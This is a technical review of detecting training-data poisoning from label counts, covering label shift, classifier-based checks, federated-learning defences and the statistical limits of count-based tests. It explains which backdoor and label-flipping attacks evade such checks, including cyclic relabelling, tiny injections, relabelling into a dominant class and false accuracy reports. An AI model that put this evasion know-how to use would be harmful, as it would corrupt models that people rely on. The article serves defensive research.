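Suppose a company screens 1,000 datasets, of which 10 (1%) are poisoned, using a check with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. The check flags 9 of the poisoned datasets and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. The 1% is an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower, in which case an even smaller share of alarms would be correct.

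The next table keeps the true positive rate at 90% and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 891 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 1% | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that this effect could make network intrusion detectors useless, because intrusions are so rare. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception reaching 1 in 1,000. In a survey for *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), 77% of the security-paper authors who replied agreed that the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare attacks are when interpreting a detector's results, was common in their field.

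The error rates of poisoning checks are hard to measure because, as the Alan Turing Institute points out, it is often unclear whether an odd example is poisoned or just unusual.

A stricter limit can be worthwhile when poisoned and clean cases score differently. The detector in *MM-BD* had a false positive rate of 11.3% on one set of image models at its default setting, which should in theory have given 5%. Making the setting ten times stricter eliminated the false positives in that test and lowered the true positive rate only from 91.3% to 82.3%.

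Without a baseline, label counts don't help distinguish poisoned data from clean but imbalanced data. The robust z-score flags the ten-class dataset both before and after the attack, so an alarm leaves the chance of poisoning at the original 1%. Raising the limit to 8 would stop the false alarm, but the check would then miss the poisoned version too.

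## Does comparing labels with a trusted baseline remove the false alarms?

A trusted baseline removes false alarms caused by permanent imbalance, but not those caused by natural changes in the label distribution. In the poisoned ten-class dataset, a defender who knows the clean shares would expect about 50 images in the smallest class, so the observed 150 is 14 standard errors too high. The largest class is within one standard error of its usual share, so the check doesn't flag it.

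This works only while the clean shares stay the same, and they often don't.

### Innocent reasons for a change

Label shift is a non-malicious change in how common the classes are, while each class looks the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, to detect the disease on chest X-rays. In January, the model classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. An outbreak can make the disease far more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray.

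A new data source can have the same effect immediately. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) compared chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and in 34.2% of the 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Adding the Mount Sinai images to the NIH images would raise the share of pneumonia from 1.2% to 10.3%. An attacker injecting only images labeled as pneumonia would have to supply about 9% of the dataset to cause the same rise.

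Labels can also change because the labelling rules do. On February 12, 2020, China began to count mild COVID-19 cases that doctors had diagnosed from symptoms, which added more than 15,000 cases in a single day, according to *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases*. The jump came from the new case definition, not from a change in the patients. But not every new rule visibly changes the counts. China issued seven editions of its diagnostic criteria in that period, and *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19* found an abrupt change with only one of them.

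Smaller labelling projects revise their rules too. Annotators for *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical text about prion diseases, at first left the word "brain" unlabelled, but the final rules counted it as an anatomical location. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), one practitioner described instructions that were incomplete or altered by the time they reached the annotators. People's judgement can also change while the rules stay the same. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that one annotator labelled 5.6% of items "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another on a different day, although the items came in random order.

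Finally, engineers change the class counts on purpose. Lipton and colleagues recommend a training set with equal numbers of examples from each class for anyone who can choose which examples to label. Doing this with the seven classes of HAM10000 would raise dermatofibroma, the rarest, from 1.1% of the data to 14.3%. A check against the original shares would falsely flag this change as a large attack.

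### Correlated examples

Ordinary tests also raise too many false alarms because they assume that examples are independent, but real examples often arrive in groups. A spam campaign can send thousands of similar emails on the same day, and a flu outbreak can fill a clinic for a week.

Let c be the correlation between any two examples in a batch in whether they belong to a given class. Each of the N examples contributes its own chance variation, and each pair of examples adds a little more. The variance of the class's share becomes

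p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)c).

When c = 0, this is the usual formula for independent examples. Even a tiny c can matter, because each example in a batch of 50,000 is paired with 49,999 others. With c = 0.001, the variance is 51 times as large and the standard error about seven times as large. For a class that normally holds 10% of the data, the smallest injection that reaches z = 3 rises from about 0.45% of the batch to about 3.2%.

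| Examples in the batch | Poisoning rate at z = 3, independent examples | Poisoning rate at z = 3, c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.45% | 3.2% |
| 5,000,000 | 0.045% | 3.2% |

More data barely help once examples are correlated. Here c = 0.001 means that the class's underlying share typically moves by about one percentage point from batch to batch. A bigger batch measures that day's share more precisely, but that day's share may still differ from the normal share. A batch of any size therefore gives no more information about the normal share than 1,000 independent examples would.

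A defender who ignores the correlation and keeps the limit for independent examples would flag the class whenever its share rose by 0.4 percentage points. With batches of 50,000 examples, this would flag about one clean batch in three, rather than the one in 740 expected if the examples were independent.

### Setting the limit from past batches

The defender can avoid this by measuring how much clean batches have varied in the past. Suppose the last ten clean batches had 50,000 examples each, and a class made up these percentages of them:

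8.8, 11.1, 9.6, 10.3, 11.5, 8.6, 10.1, 9.4, 10.9, 9.7.

The mean is 10% and the standard deviation is 0.965 percentage points. If the examples were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.134 points, so the variance is about 52 times what chance alone would produce. This ratio, called the dispersion factor, estimates 1 + (N − 1)c, so c is about 0.001 here.

The defender could set the limit three standard deviations above the mean, but ten batches give only rough estimates of both. Allowing for error in the mean increases the standard deviation by about 5%. To allow for error in the standard deviation and keep the false positive rate at one in 740, the defender would replace the multiplier 3 with about 4.1, from Student's t-distribution. The limit is then 14.1%, which an attacker reaches on average at a poisoning rate of about 4.6%, or 2,300 examples. With 100 past batches and the same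 standard deviation, the limit would be about 13.0%.

Toxicologists have a similar problem when they check whether an untreated group of laboratory animals looks normal compared with earlier ones. Budig, Schaarschmidt and Menssen (2026), in *Prediction intervals for overdispersed multinomial data with application to historical controls*, compared ways to set limits on every category at once. They call the common rule of the mean plus or minus two standard deviations inadequate for this purpose. In their simulations, limits based on a bell curve often failed to contain the intended 95% of new untreated groups, especially with few past groups or small expected counts.

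The errors also depended on how common a category was. For rare categories, the upper limit tended to be too low and the lower limit unnecessarily cautious. A defender using such limits on imbalanced data would get too many false alarms when small classes grew, which is the change an injection attack produces.

Budig and colleagues got better results by simulation. Their method simulates thousands of histories with the observed amount of variation, each followed by one new group, and adjusts the limits until they contain the new group 95% of the time. Two versions that set separate upper and lower limits for each category gave the most balanced errors. But with ten categories, ten animals per group and only five or ten past groups, even these limits sometimes contained only 75% of clean groups, so one in four would have raised a false alarm.

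A standard limit can't replace this work, because its false alarm rate depends on batch size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches at random from the same census data as the baseline, so any alarm was false. With a conventional PSI limit of 0.2, the check raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches had 50 records, on about 12 days when they had 150, and on almost none when they had 250 or more.

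A threshold that avoids false alarms may also miss most real changes. *What Changed?* (2026) describes tests of detectors that look for changes in a model's error rate. When tuned to give no false alarms on unchanging data, one detector missed every case of one type of change and another missed 60%. Two more gave false alarms at every setting tried.

Past batches are useful only if they are clean and representative. Ten summer batches are a poor guide to January. If the last of the ten batches above had been poisoned, with a share of 15% instead of 9.7%, the limit for the next batch would have risen from 14.1% to 18.4%.

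### Checking the labels against a classifier

Label counts alone can't show whether a class has become more common or some labels have been flipped to it, but the contents of the examples can. If the class has become more common, more examples will look like it, whereas flipping labels leaves the examples themselves unchanged. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) sets out the underlying logic. If each class looks the same as before, any change in the inputs must come from a change in the class shares. If the inputs as a whole haven't changed but the labels have, the relationship between inputs and labels must have changed.

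Lipton and colleagues used this idea to estimate class shares in new data that has no labels. Their method, black box shift estimation (BBSE), needs a classifier and its confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to examples of each true class. If C_ij is the fraction of class-j examples that the classifier assigns to class i, and q_j is the unknown true share of class j, then

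share predicted as class i = Σ_j C_ij · q_j.

The defender measures C on trusted examples that the classifier didn't train on, counts the classifier's predictions on the new data, and solves these equations for the true shares. The defender does have labels for the new data but can't trust them, so they compare the shares in those labels with the estimated shares.

Suppose a class's labelled share rises from 10% to 16% in a batch of 1,000 examples. A trusted classifier recognises 90% of the class's true examples (its recall) and wrongly assigns 2% of other examples to the class. If the rise is real, the classifier should find 144 of the 160 true examples and add about 17 others, or 161 in total. If someone flipped 60 labels to this class, only 100 examples truly belong to it, and the classifier should find 90 of them and add 18 others, or 108 in total.

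| | Labelled share | True share | Share the classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 10% | 10.8% |
| Real rise | 16% | 16% | 16.1% |
| Flipped labels | 16% | 10% | 10.8% |

With only two outcomes (in the class or not), the equations reduce to

true share = (predicted share − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02).

A predicted share of 10.8% gives a true share of 10%, which contradicts the labels.

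This comparison is fairly sensitive. If the labels are right and the classifier's errors are independent, the number of predictions has a standard error of about 5.6, so 108 is more than nine standard errors below the expected 161. About 19 flipped labels, or 1.9% of the batch, would be enough to put the count three standard errors below the expected number. Natural swings in the class's share don't widen this margin, because the defender compares the predictions with the labels of the same batch.

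The method is still limited because the defender only estimates the classifier's error rates. In a batch of 50,000 examples, the smallest detectable amount of label flipping would be about 0.3% if those rates were known exactly. If they are estimated from 5,000 trusted examples, 500 of them in the class, it is about 1%, and a bigger batch hardly lowers it.

A simpler approach is to test whether the classifier's outputs have changed, without estimating any shares. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such tests on two standard image collections, altering the images or removing part of a class. One test counts the predicted labels and applies a chi-square test. Another compares the probabilities the classifier gives to every class, testing each class separately and applying a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 new images, the first detected 46% of the changes and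 the second 70%.

Using the probabilities was better because a classifier can become less sure of an answer without changing it. But removing some or all of one class was among the hardest changes to detect. Even the test that used probabilities found it only 40% of the time with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. A defender who sees labels change but gets no alarm from this test has only weak evidence of flipping. Comparing the predictions with the new labels, as in the 16% example, is more informative.

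When both the old and new data have labels, the defender can also test whether each class still looks the same. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, split the total difference between two datasets into two parts:

total difference = difference in class shares + difference within classes.

Each part is a KL divergence. To test the second part, their method shuffles which dataset each example came from, but only among examples with the same label, and checks whether the real difference is larger than the differences after shuffling. In experiments that changed only the class shares, using two image collections and a set of product reviews, the method correctly found no change within classes. Flipped labels should produce such a change, because they mix examples from other classes into the class. In the example above, 60 of the 160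 examples now labelled as the class belong to other classes.

### Where the classifier check fails

The check depends on examples of each class looking the same as before, so that the classifier's error rates still apply. If the rate of false assignments rose from 2% to 8% on the new data, the classifier would assign about 162 examples to the class after the flipping attack, and the attack would look like a real rise. If recall instead fell from 90% to 57%, the classifier would assign only 108 examples to the class after a real rise, and the rise would look like an attack.

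Such changes are common when data come from a new place. The pneumonia detectors that Zech and colleagues trained at one hospital system did worse at another in several comparisons. A model trained on Mount Sinai images scored a random pneumonia X-ray above a random one without pneumonia 80% of the time on new Mount Sinai images, but 72% of the time on images from the National Institutes of Health. The images differed so much that another model could identify which of those two hospital systems an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy.

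Classes can also change gradually. Maia Polo and colleagues examined Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, labeled by whether a person would fall behind on a debt. Differences within the classes grew from the start, probably because people's use of credit changes with the economy. Even a random split of a clean dataset may still produce false alarms. Rabanser and colleagues found that the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, differed significantly because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

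Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to check the assumption that only the class shares have changed. The defender reweights the old data to match the estimated new shares, then tests whether the reweighted inputs resemble the new ones. If the assumption holds, any remaining difference should be small enough to be due to chance.

Comparing labels with a trusted baseline doesn't help when the labelling rule changes, because a new rule produces the same evidence as label flipping. A classifier that had learned China's earlier definition of a COVID-19 case would have disagreed with thousands of new labels on February 12, 2020, though nobody had tampered with them. The defender can only tell a rule change from an attack by asking whoever wrote the rules.

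The classifier must also be trustworthy, because one trained on earlier poisoned data may have learned the attacker's labels. A backdoored classifier would assign new examples with the trigger to the target class, matching their false labels. Even with a clean classifier, an attacker could add examples that truly belong to the target class, and the check would detect a real rise in that class but not its cause. Rabanser and colleagues don't offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks.

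Imbalance causes problems here too. Suppose a class rises from 0.5% to 0.8% of the 1,000 examples, the same proportional increase as from 10% to 16%. With the same error rates, the classifier should assign about 27 examples to the class if the rise is real and 24 if someone flipped labels. In both cases, about 20 of these are misclassified examples from other classes, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The defender would need about 26,000 examples to separate the two explanations by three standard errors.

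A classifier may never predict a rare class. The equations then have no unique solution, because no prediction singles out that class. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the classifier's probabilities instead of its final answers, or merging classes, although the merged classes can't then be estimated separately. Classes that the classifier does predict but often confuses can also cause trouble. With 30% recall and a 20% rate of false assignments, the formula divides by 0.1, so it multiplies any error in the predicted share by ten. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) identifies this amplification as a limitation of BBSE.

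Two newer estimators still rely on the main assumption, that the classes themselves haven't changed. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) updates its estimate of each class's share after each example instead of using a confusion matrix. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) also requires that no class look like a mixture of the others.

When the labels and the classifier disagree, checking a few examples by hand may show which is right. If 60 of the 160 labels are false, a random sample of ten has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. A single false label could be an ordinary mistake, but an attack of this size would put nearly four in the sample on average.

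An ordinary test will raise too many false alarms if a reviewer checks the result after every example and stops when it seems convincing. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a test that allows this repeated checking. The user proposes a shift, such as a rise from 10% to 16%, and the test measures the evidence for it as correct labels arrive, without a sample size fixed in advance. The paper still recommends methods such as BBSE for estimating the size of a shift from unlabelled data.

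## What happens when contributors hold different mixes of classes?

A baseline treats one set of class shares as normal for clean data, but each contributor's clean data may have a different normal mix. This is a constant problem in federated learning, where participants, called clients, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send the resulting changes, called updates, to a central server. The server averages the updates into a new shared model and starts another round.

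Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, give Google's phone keyboard as an example. They point out that clients' data differ because, for instance, people have different shopping habits and different mammals live in different places. An honest client can therefore hold a very unusual mix of labels.

Suppose each of the ten digits makes up a tenth of all the clients' data, and one honest client holds 1,000 images, 800 of them sevens. A check against the overall label frequencies would put that client's count of sevens about 74 standard errors above the expected 100. The server usually can't run this check because it has no access to the labels. It has to assess clients using their updates or what they report, and both depend on the label mix.

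Researchers usually simulate these differences by splitting a standard dataset among clients according to a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. The smaller α is, the more the clients' mixes differ. At α = 1 the skew is mild, while at α = 0.1 many clients hold most of their examples in a few classes.

### Accuracy reports without a correction

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) measure the problem most clearly in *AntiFLipper*, a defence against label flipping. Each client reports the shared model's accuracy on that client's own data. If a client has flipped its labels, the model should disagree with many of them, so the accuracy should be low. The server compares each report with the average, lowers its trust in clients below the average, and permanently excludes those whose trust stays too low for several rounds.

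This worked well in the first version of the paper. The test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with mild skew and 8 of 20 clients flipping labels. The final model was 68.2% accurate, compared with 64.6% for the next best defence and 51.0% for plain averaging. But the paper measured only accuracy, test error and computing time, so its results don't show how many honest clients the server excluded.

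Rahman and colleagues have since revised the paper and tested the uncorrected reports with 20 honest clients and no attackers. At one level of skew, the server wrongly excluded an average of 16.0 clients, a false positive rate of 80%. At a stronger level, it excluded 18.3, or about 92%, and the model's accuracy fell to 16.3%. Plain averaging reached 57.6% accuracy under strong skew, and random guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

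So many exclusions are possible because each one makes others more likely. Suppose the model is bad at recognising cats, so clients with many cat photographs score below average. Once the server excludes those clients, the model trains on fewer cat photographs and gets worse at recognising cats. Other clients with some cat photographs then score lower too. Removing the lowest scorers also raises the average, which leaves more of the remaining clients below it.

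The full defence has a cap that keeps at least 60% of clients, so it can exclude no more than 8 out of 20. The cap must have been off in the runs that excluded 16.0 and 18.3 clients. With the cap on, the server excluded 8.0 honest clients under the stronger skew, but accuracy was still about 16%, probably because clients kept with very little trust have very little influence on the model.

Other rules that compare clients with the average can flag honest clients when nobody is attacking. Some detectors give each client an error score and flag those with above-average scores. According to *FL-CLEANER* (2025), such detectors flag almost half of the clients when all of them are honest. The paper's own method starts with the client that has the lowest error and adds others in order until it reaches a large gap between scores. In the worst case, this excluded fewer than 1% of honest clients.

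### Subtracting the expected accuracy

The revised version of *AntiFLipper* compares each client's accuracy with what the server should expect for that client's labels:

r_j = a_j − Σ_k π_jk · Â_k.

Here a_j is the accuracy that client j reports, π_jk is the share of client j's examples labelled as class k, and Â_k is the model's accuracy on class k, which the server estimates by pooling the clients' results for that class.

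For example, suppose a model is 90% accurate on an easy class and 50% accurate on a hard one. An honest client with equal numbers of examples from each would report 70%. An honest client with 80% of its examples in the hard class would report only 58%, because 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58. The expected accuracy for that mix is also 58%, so the corrected score is zero.

If an attacker joins with 90% of its examples in the easy class and then flips a random quarter of its labels, the model agrees with 68% of the resulting labels.

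| Client | Reported accuracy | Expected accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, equal mix | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Honest, 80% hard class | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Attacker, a quarter of labels flipped | 68% | 78% | −10 |

Without the correction, the attacker looks more trustworthy than the second honest client. With it, only the attacker has a negative score.

An honest client's score is zero only on average. If the second client had just 100 examples, chance would typically move its score by about five points in either direction. The correction also assumes that the model is equally accurate on a class whichever client holds it, much as the methods for label shift over time assume that each class keeps the same appearance. Li and colleagues mention that parked cars in photographs are covered in snow in some regions. An honest client with photographs of snow-covered cars could score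 below zero because they are harder to recognise.

With the correction, the server excluded no honest clients under strong skew without attackers. Rahman and colleagues also compared the revised defence with six others when 40% of clients were attackers. It was the only one to catch every attacker without excluding an honest client on both CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, whether the clients' data was similar or moderately skewed. On moderately skewed CIFAR-10, it was also more accurate than all six.

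Attackers were harder to catch under strong skew. The defence caught 23 of 24 across three runs but needed more rounds to do so, and the attack succeeded less often than under any of the other six defences. When nobody attacked, accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 57.6% for plain averaging, even though the server excluded no one. The defence weights clients by trust, whereas plain averaging usually gives more weight to clients with more examples. Rahman and colleagues haven't tested combining the two weighting methods.

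### False reports and privacy

The correction depends on accurate estimates of class accuracy, and attackers' data contributes to those estimates. Suppose the model is 50% accurate on a class, but an attacker supplies 60% of the examples with that label, and the model's predictions match only 10% of the attacker's labels. If the server counts every client's examples equally, it will estimate an accuracy of 26%. The attacker will then appear to be 16 points below the expected accuracy instead of 40. This distortion is more likely under strong skew, because one client may hold most of a class's examples.

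An attacker can also lie by training on flipped labels but reporting the model's accuracy on the original, correct ones. In the first round, before the flipped labels have affected the shared model, this report looks just like an honest client's. Rahman and colleagues prove that no detector using only the reports can do better than chance in that round. In later rounds the model may carry some trace of the flipped labels, but a defender can't rely on that.

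The revised defence therefore also checks each client's update to the model's final layer, which chooses between classes. The server compares these updates with their median and looks for any that point in an unusual direction. The defence still caught every attacker who falsified reports under moderate skew, but only 1 of 24 under strong skew, because honest clients with different classes also send final-layer updates that point in different directions.

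The correction also reduces privacy, because each client has to tell the server how many examples of each class it holds. A hospital's counts might reveal how many of its patients have each disease. The server needs only the totals across clients, so a cryptographic method called secure aggregation could add up the counts without revealing any individual client's. Each client would then calculate its corrected score and send only that. Rahman and colleagues propose this version but haven't built it.

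Keeping the counts secret might not be enough, since updates can also reveal them. *Fed-Listing* (2026) describes an attack on models that learn from networks of connected items. The server uses changes to the final layer to infer a client's label distribution, but it needs some similar data of its own.

### Judging clients by their updates

Several defences need no reports and use only the updates. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) introduced one now known as LFighter. It relies on the final layer having a separate set of numbers for each class. If an attacker relabels cats as dogs, the attacker's update pushes the numbers for those two classes in a very different direction from an honest update.

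In one experiment, a client's model was trained once on honest data and once with its cats relabelled as dogs. The directions of the two complete updates were only 0.41 degrees apart, but their parts for the cat and dog classes were 115 degrees apart.

LFighter finds the two classes with the largest changes, sorts the clients into two groups by their updates for those classes, and leaves one group out of that round's average. It favours dropping the smaller group or the one whose members are more alike, since attackers with the same goal tend to send similar updates. So it drops at least one client each round even if all are honest. The damage may be small, because a dropped client can return in the next round. In tests without attackers, accuracy on the class that attackers would target was nearly as stable as with plain averaging.

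When each client holds only one class, LFighter forms as many groups as needed and also drops any client that fits into none of them. Jebreel and colleagues report no false positives in this setting, using handwritten digits and 100 clients, but they don't give a false positive rate for milder skew. An honest client could still be dropped if it were the only one with a rare class. Their experiment couldn't show this for the two digits involved in the attack, because ten clients held each of them.

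*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a baseline of normal updates from the first 5 to 15 rounds, which are assumed to be free of attackers. The server finds the main group of similar updates in those rounds and measures how much they vary, then rejects later updates that fall too far outside that range. In one test on network traffic at α = 0.5, with a quarter of the clients attacking, the model still recognised 77% of examples in the class under attack. With each of the four other defences, it recognised almost none.

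That is a large improvement, but the paper doesn't report how many honest clients GShield rejects. The method builds its baseline only from updates in the main group, even in the rounds it assumes are safe. It could therefore exclude an honest client with unusual classes from the start and later reject it for not matching the baseline.

Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, did measure wrongful rejections. Their server tests how each update changes the model's accuracy on 1,000 trusted images of digits. It then compares that change with those from other clients in the same round to get a robust z-score, and rejects updates that score below −3.5. It also rejects updates with an unusual direction or size. The last column below is calculated from their results, assuming that attackers sent 20% of the updates in the attacked runs.

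| Skew | Attackers | Attackers' updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Share of rejected updates that were honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | None | – | 10.1% | 100% |
| α = 0.5 | 20% | 95.8% | 9.7% | 29% |
| α = 0.1 | 20% | 88.6% | 23.1% | 51% |

Under the stronger skew, about half of the rejected updates came from honest clients. Shrestha and Joshi didn't determine which honest clients sent them, so it's unclear whether those with the most unusual label mixes had updates rejected most often.

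*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method with a much lower false positive rate, at least in the setting it was tuned for. To find clients that are planting backdoors, the server trains each client's model to do worse on ten clean images, then flags clients whose models get worse unusually fast compared with the median. At α = 0.1, with 4 attackers among 20 clients, the server rejected 95.2% of malicious clients and only 1.65% of honest ones, and backdoors succeeded 0.5% of the time on average.

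Kim and colleagues set the rejection limit using earlier runs without attackers, as a defender might do with past clean batches. When they kept the same limit for a different dataset and model, backdoors succeeded 26% of the time, even though the skew was milder.

A server can also reduce a suspicious client's influence without rejecting its updates. Shrestha and Joshi tried this at α = 0.1 and reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 95.3% with rejection, although the server accepted every malicious update. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust, a method that gives more weight to updates resembling one that the server computes from its own clean data. When half the clients were flipping labels, FLTrust cut their combined weight from 50% to 40% and excluded no clients. But FLTrust did badly in Kim and colleagues' test with stronger skew, even with 500 clean images on the server. Accuracy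 on ordinary images was 27%, about half that of plain averaging, and backdoors still succeeded 93% of the time.

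## Which attacks leave label counts almost unchanged?

A label-frequency check misses an attack when the poisoned dataset's label counts could easily have come from clean data. A better statistic can't fix this, because the size of the change in the counts limits how well any test based on them can detect the attack.

### The limit on any test that uses only counts

Suppose clean datasets from some source have a particular set of label counts c with probability P(c), and datasets from the same source have it with probability Q(c) after an attack. The total variation distance between P and Q is half the sum of their differences, ignoring signs:

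TV = ½ Σ |Q(c) − P(c)|.

It is 0 if the attack leaves the distribution of counts unchanged, and 1 if no set of counts can occur both with and without the attack. For every test that uses only the counts,

TPR − FPR ≤ TV.

This can be proved by treating such a test as a list of the counts that raise an alarm. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the sum of Q(c) over that list, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the sum of P(c), so TPR − FPR is the sum of Q(c) − P(c). This sum is largest when the list contains exactly those c for which Q(c) is bigger than P(c), which makes it the total of all the positive differences. Since P and Q each add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel out, so the positive ones add up to half the sum of |Q(c) − P(c)| over all c, which is TV. Adding randomness to the test doesn't help, because a random test is an average of tests with fixed lists.

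If label counts have the same distribution in clean and poisoned datasets, any check that uses only those counts has equal true and false positive rates at every threshold. This applies to chi-square, PSI, the robust z-score and a neural network trained only on counts. A stricter threshold lowers both rates together, and if 1% of all datasets are poisoned, 1% of the flagged datasets are too.

When an attack shifts a class's count by z standard errors and the counts roughly follow a bell curve, the distance is about

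TV = 2Φ(z/2) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Shift in standard errors | Largest possible TPR − FPR | Best TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1% |
| 0.5 | 20 points | 3% |
| 1 | 38 points | 9% |
| 2 | 68 points | 37% |
| 3 | 87 points | 75% |
| 5 | 99 points | over 99% |

The middle column overstates how well a defender is likely to do. With a shift of one standard error, a test reaches the 38-point gap only by flagging 31% of clean datasets.

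The distance also depends on how much clean counts vary. If a defender has an exact record of the original counts, P allows only one outcome, so the defender would notice a single changed total. Natural variation makes changes harder to detect. In a dataset of 50,000 independent examples, injecting 224 more into a class with a 10% share causes a shift of three standard errors. With the slight correlation of 0.001 from the earlier example, the same attack causes a shift of only 0.42 standard errors, and the largest possible gap falls from 87 points to about 17.

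### Attacks that don't change the counts at all

Clean-label attacks that modify existing examples leave the label counts unchanged, as do attacks that swap equal numbers of labels between classes. The label distributions P and Q are then identical, and the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0. In a dataset of digits with ten equal classes, an attacker could relabel every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on, with every 9 becoming 0. Every label would be wrong, but the count for each class would stay the same.

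Random label flipping can be just as hard to detect. If each clean label is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, replacing some labels at random leaves the distribution of counts the same at any poisoning rate. Random flips still made logistic regression less accurate in Khan and Abusaqer's digit experiment.

Random flips are easier to detect in an imbalanced dataset, if the defender has a good baseline, because they shrink large classes and enlarge small ones. If an attacker randomly flipped 5% of the labels in the skin-lesion collection HAM10000, the rarest class would grow from 115 images to about 192, a shift of about seven standard errors. The number of ordinary mole images would fall from 6,705 to about 6,397, a shift of more than six standard errors.

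### Attacks with very few examples

Adding a fixed number of examples to a class shifts its share of the labels less as the dataset grows. In a dataset of 50,000, adding fifty examples to a class with a 10% share shifts that share by 0.67 standard errors, so a check's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 26 percentage points. In a dataset of five million, the shift is 0.067 standard errors and the difference is at most about three points.

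Five added photographs were enough for one of Chen and colleagues' backdoor attacks on face recognition. Even if all 1,283 people in their dataset had been equally likely to appear in each image, no test based on label counts could have had a true positive rate more than about nine percentage points above its false positive rate.

### Relabelling into a class that is already large

Imbalance can also make a backdoor more effective. Lin and colleagues tested this on MNIST by removing images from some of the digit classes. They then added a trigger to images from the nine smaller classes and relabelled them as the largest class. With the number of poisoned images fixed, the attack success rate rose as the imbalance ratio ρ increased from 1 to 200, under both step and long-tailed imbalance. Under severe step imbalance, poisoning 18 images, or 0.3% of the training set, was enough for a success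 rate above 95%.

Part of the increase could simply reflect a higher poisoning rate, because thinning out the classes shrinks the dataset. Eighteen images are 0.3% of about 6,000 but only 0.03% of the full 60,000. So Lin and colleagues also compared balanced and imbalanced sets at the same rate of 0.3%, and the imbalanced set was still more vulnerable. They found the same pattern in nine attacks with triggers too faint to work reliably. Success rose with imbalance in all nine, by between 6 and 23 percentage points from ρ = 1 to ρ = 200. These are four of them:

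| Attack with a faint trigger | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.8% | 14.5% | 21.8% |
| Blend | 16.3% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| Sleeper Agent | 28.6% | 36.9% | 48.6% |
| WaNet | 35.8% | 46.0% | 55.1% |

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing bias towards the largest class, since the attacker is pushing it towards an answer it already favours. But some of the increase in success rate may have nothing to do with the trigger, because a model that wrongly assigns ordinary images to the largest class will assign some triggered ones there whether or not it has learned the trigger. The paper's AUC on clean images, which stayed near 99% at ρ = 200, does not rule this out. AUC reflects how well a model ranks its answers, and a model can rank them well and still choose the largest class too often.

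The 18 relabelled images would also be hard to detect by counting labels. With ρ = 200 and nine small classes, the large class holds about 96% of the data. In a set of 6,000 images, its count has a standard error of about 16, so 18 extra images shift it by 1.1 standard errors. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible test would detect this attack about 12% of the time.

Adding 18 new images to the large class would be even harder to detect, with a shift of about 0.05 standard errors. Relabelling examples drawn from all the other classes in proportion to their size causes a shift 1/(1 − p) times as large as adding the same number of new examples, where p is the target class's share of the dataset. The shift is only 11% larger for a class with a 10% share, but about 23 times as large for one with a 96% share.

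The size of the shift in label counts depends on which class the relabelled examples come from. Suppose an attacker relabelled 30 images in HAM10000 as ordinary moles. The combined shift would be about one standard error if the images came from the 1,113 melanomas, and about 2.8 standard errors if they came from the 115 dermatofibromas. A defender with a baseline should therefore check whether any small class has shrunk, as well as whether a large one has grown.

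### When the target class is rare

An attacker who wants the model to choose a rare class has a harder time avoiding detection. In *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested four existing attacks on two long-tailed sets of small photographs, one with ten classes (ρ = 50) and one with 100 (ρ = 10). They assumed that the attacker also controls the training, which is a stronger attacker than most poisoning research assumes. The table gives the average success rates for target classes in the largest and smallest thirds.

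| Attack | Changes labels? | Large target, 10 classes | Small target, 10 classes | Large target, 100 classes | Small target, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
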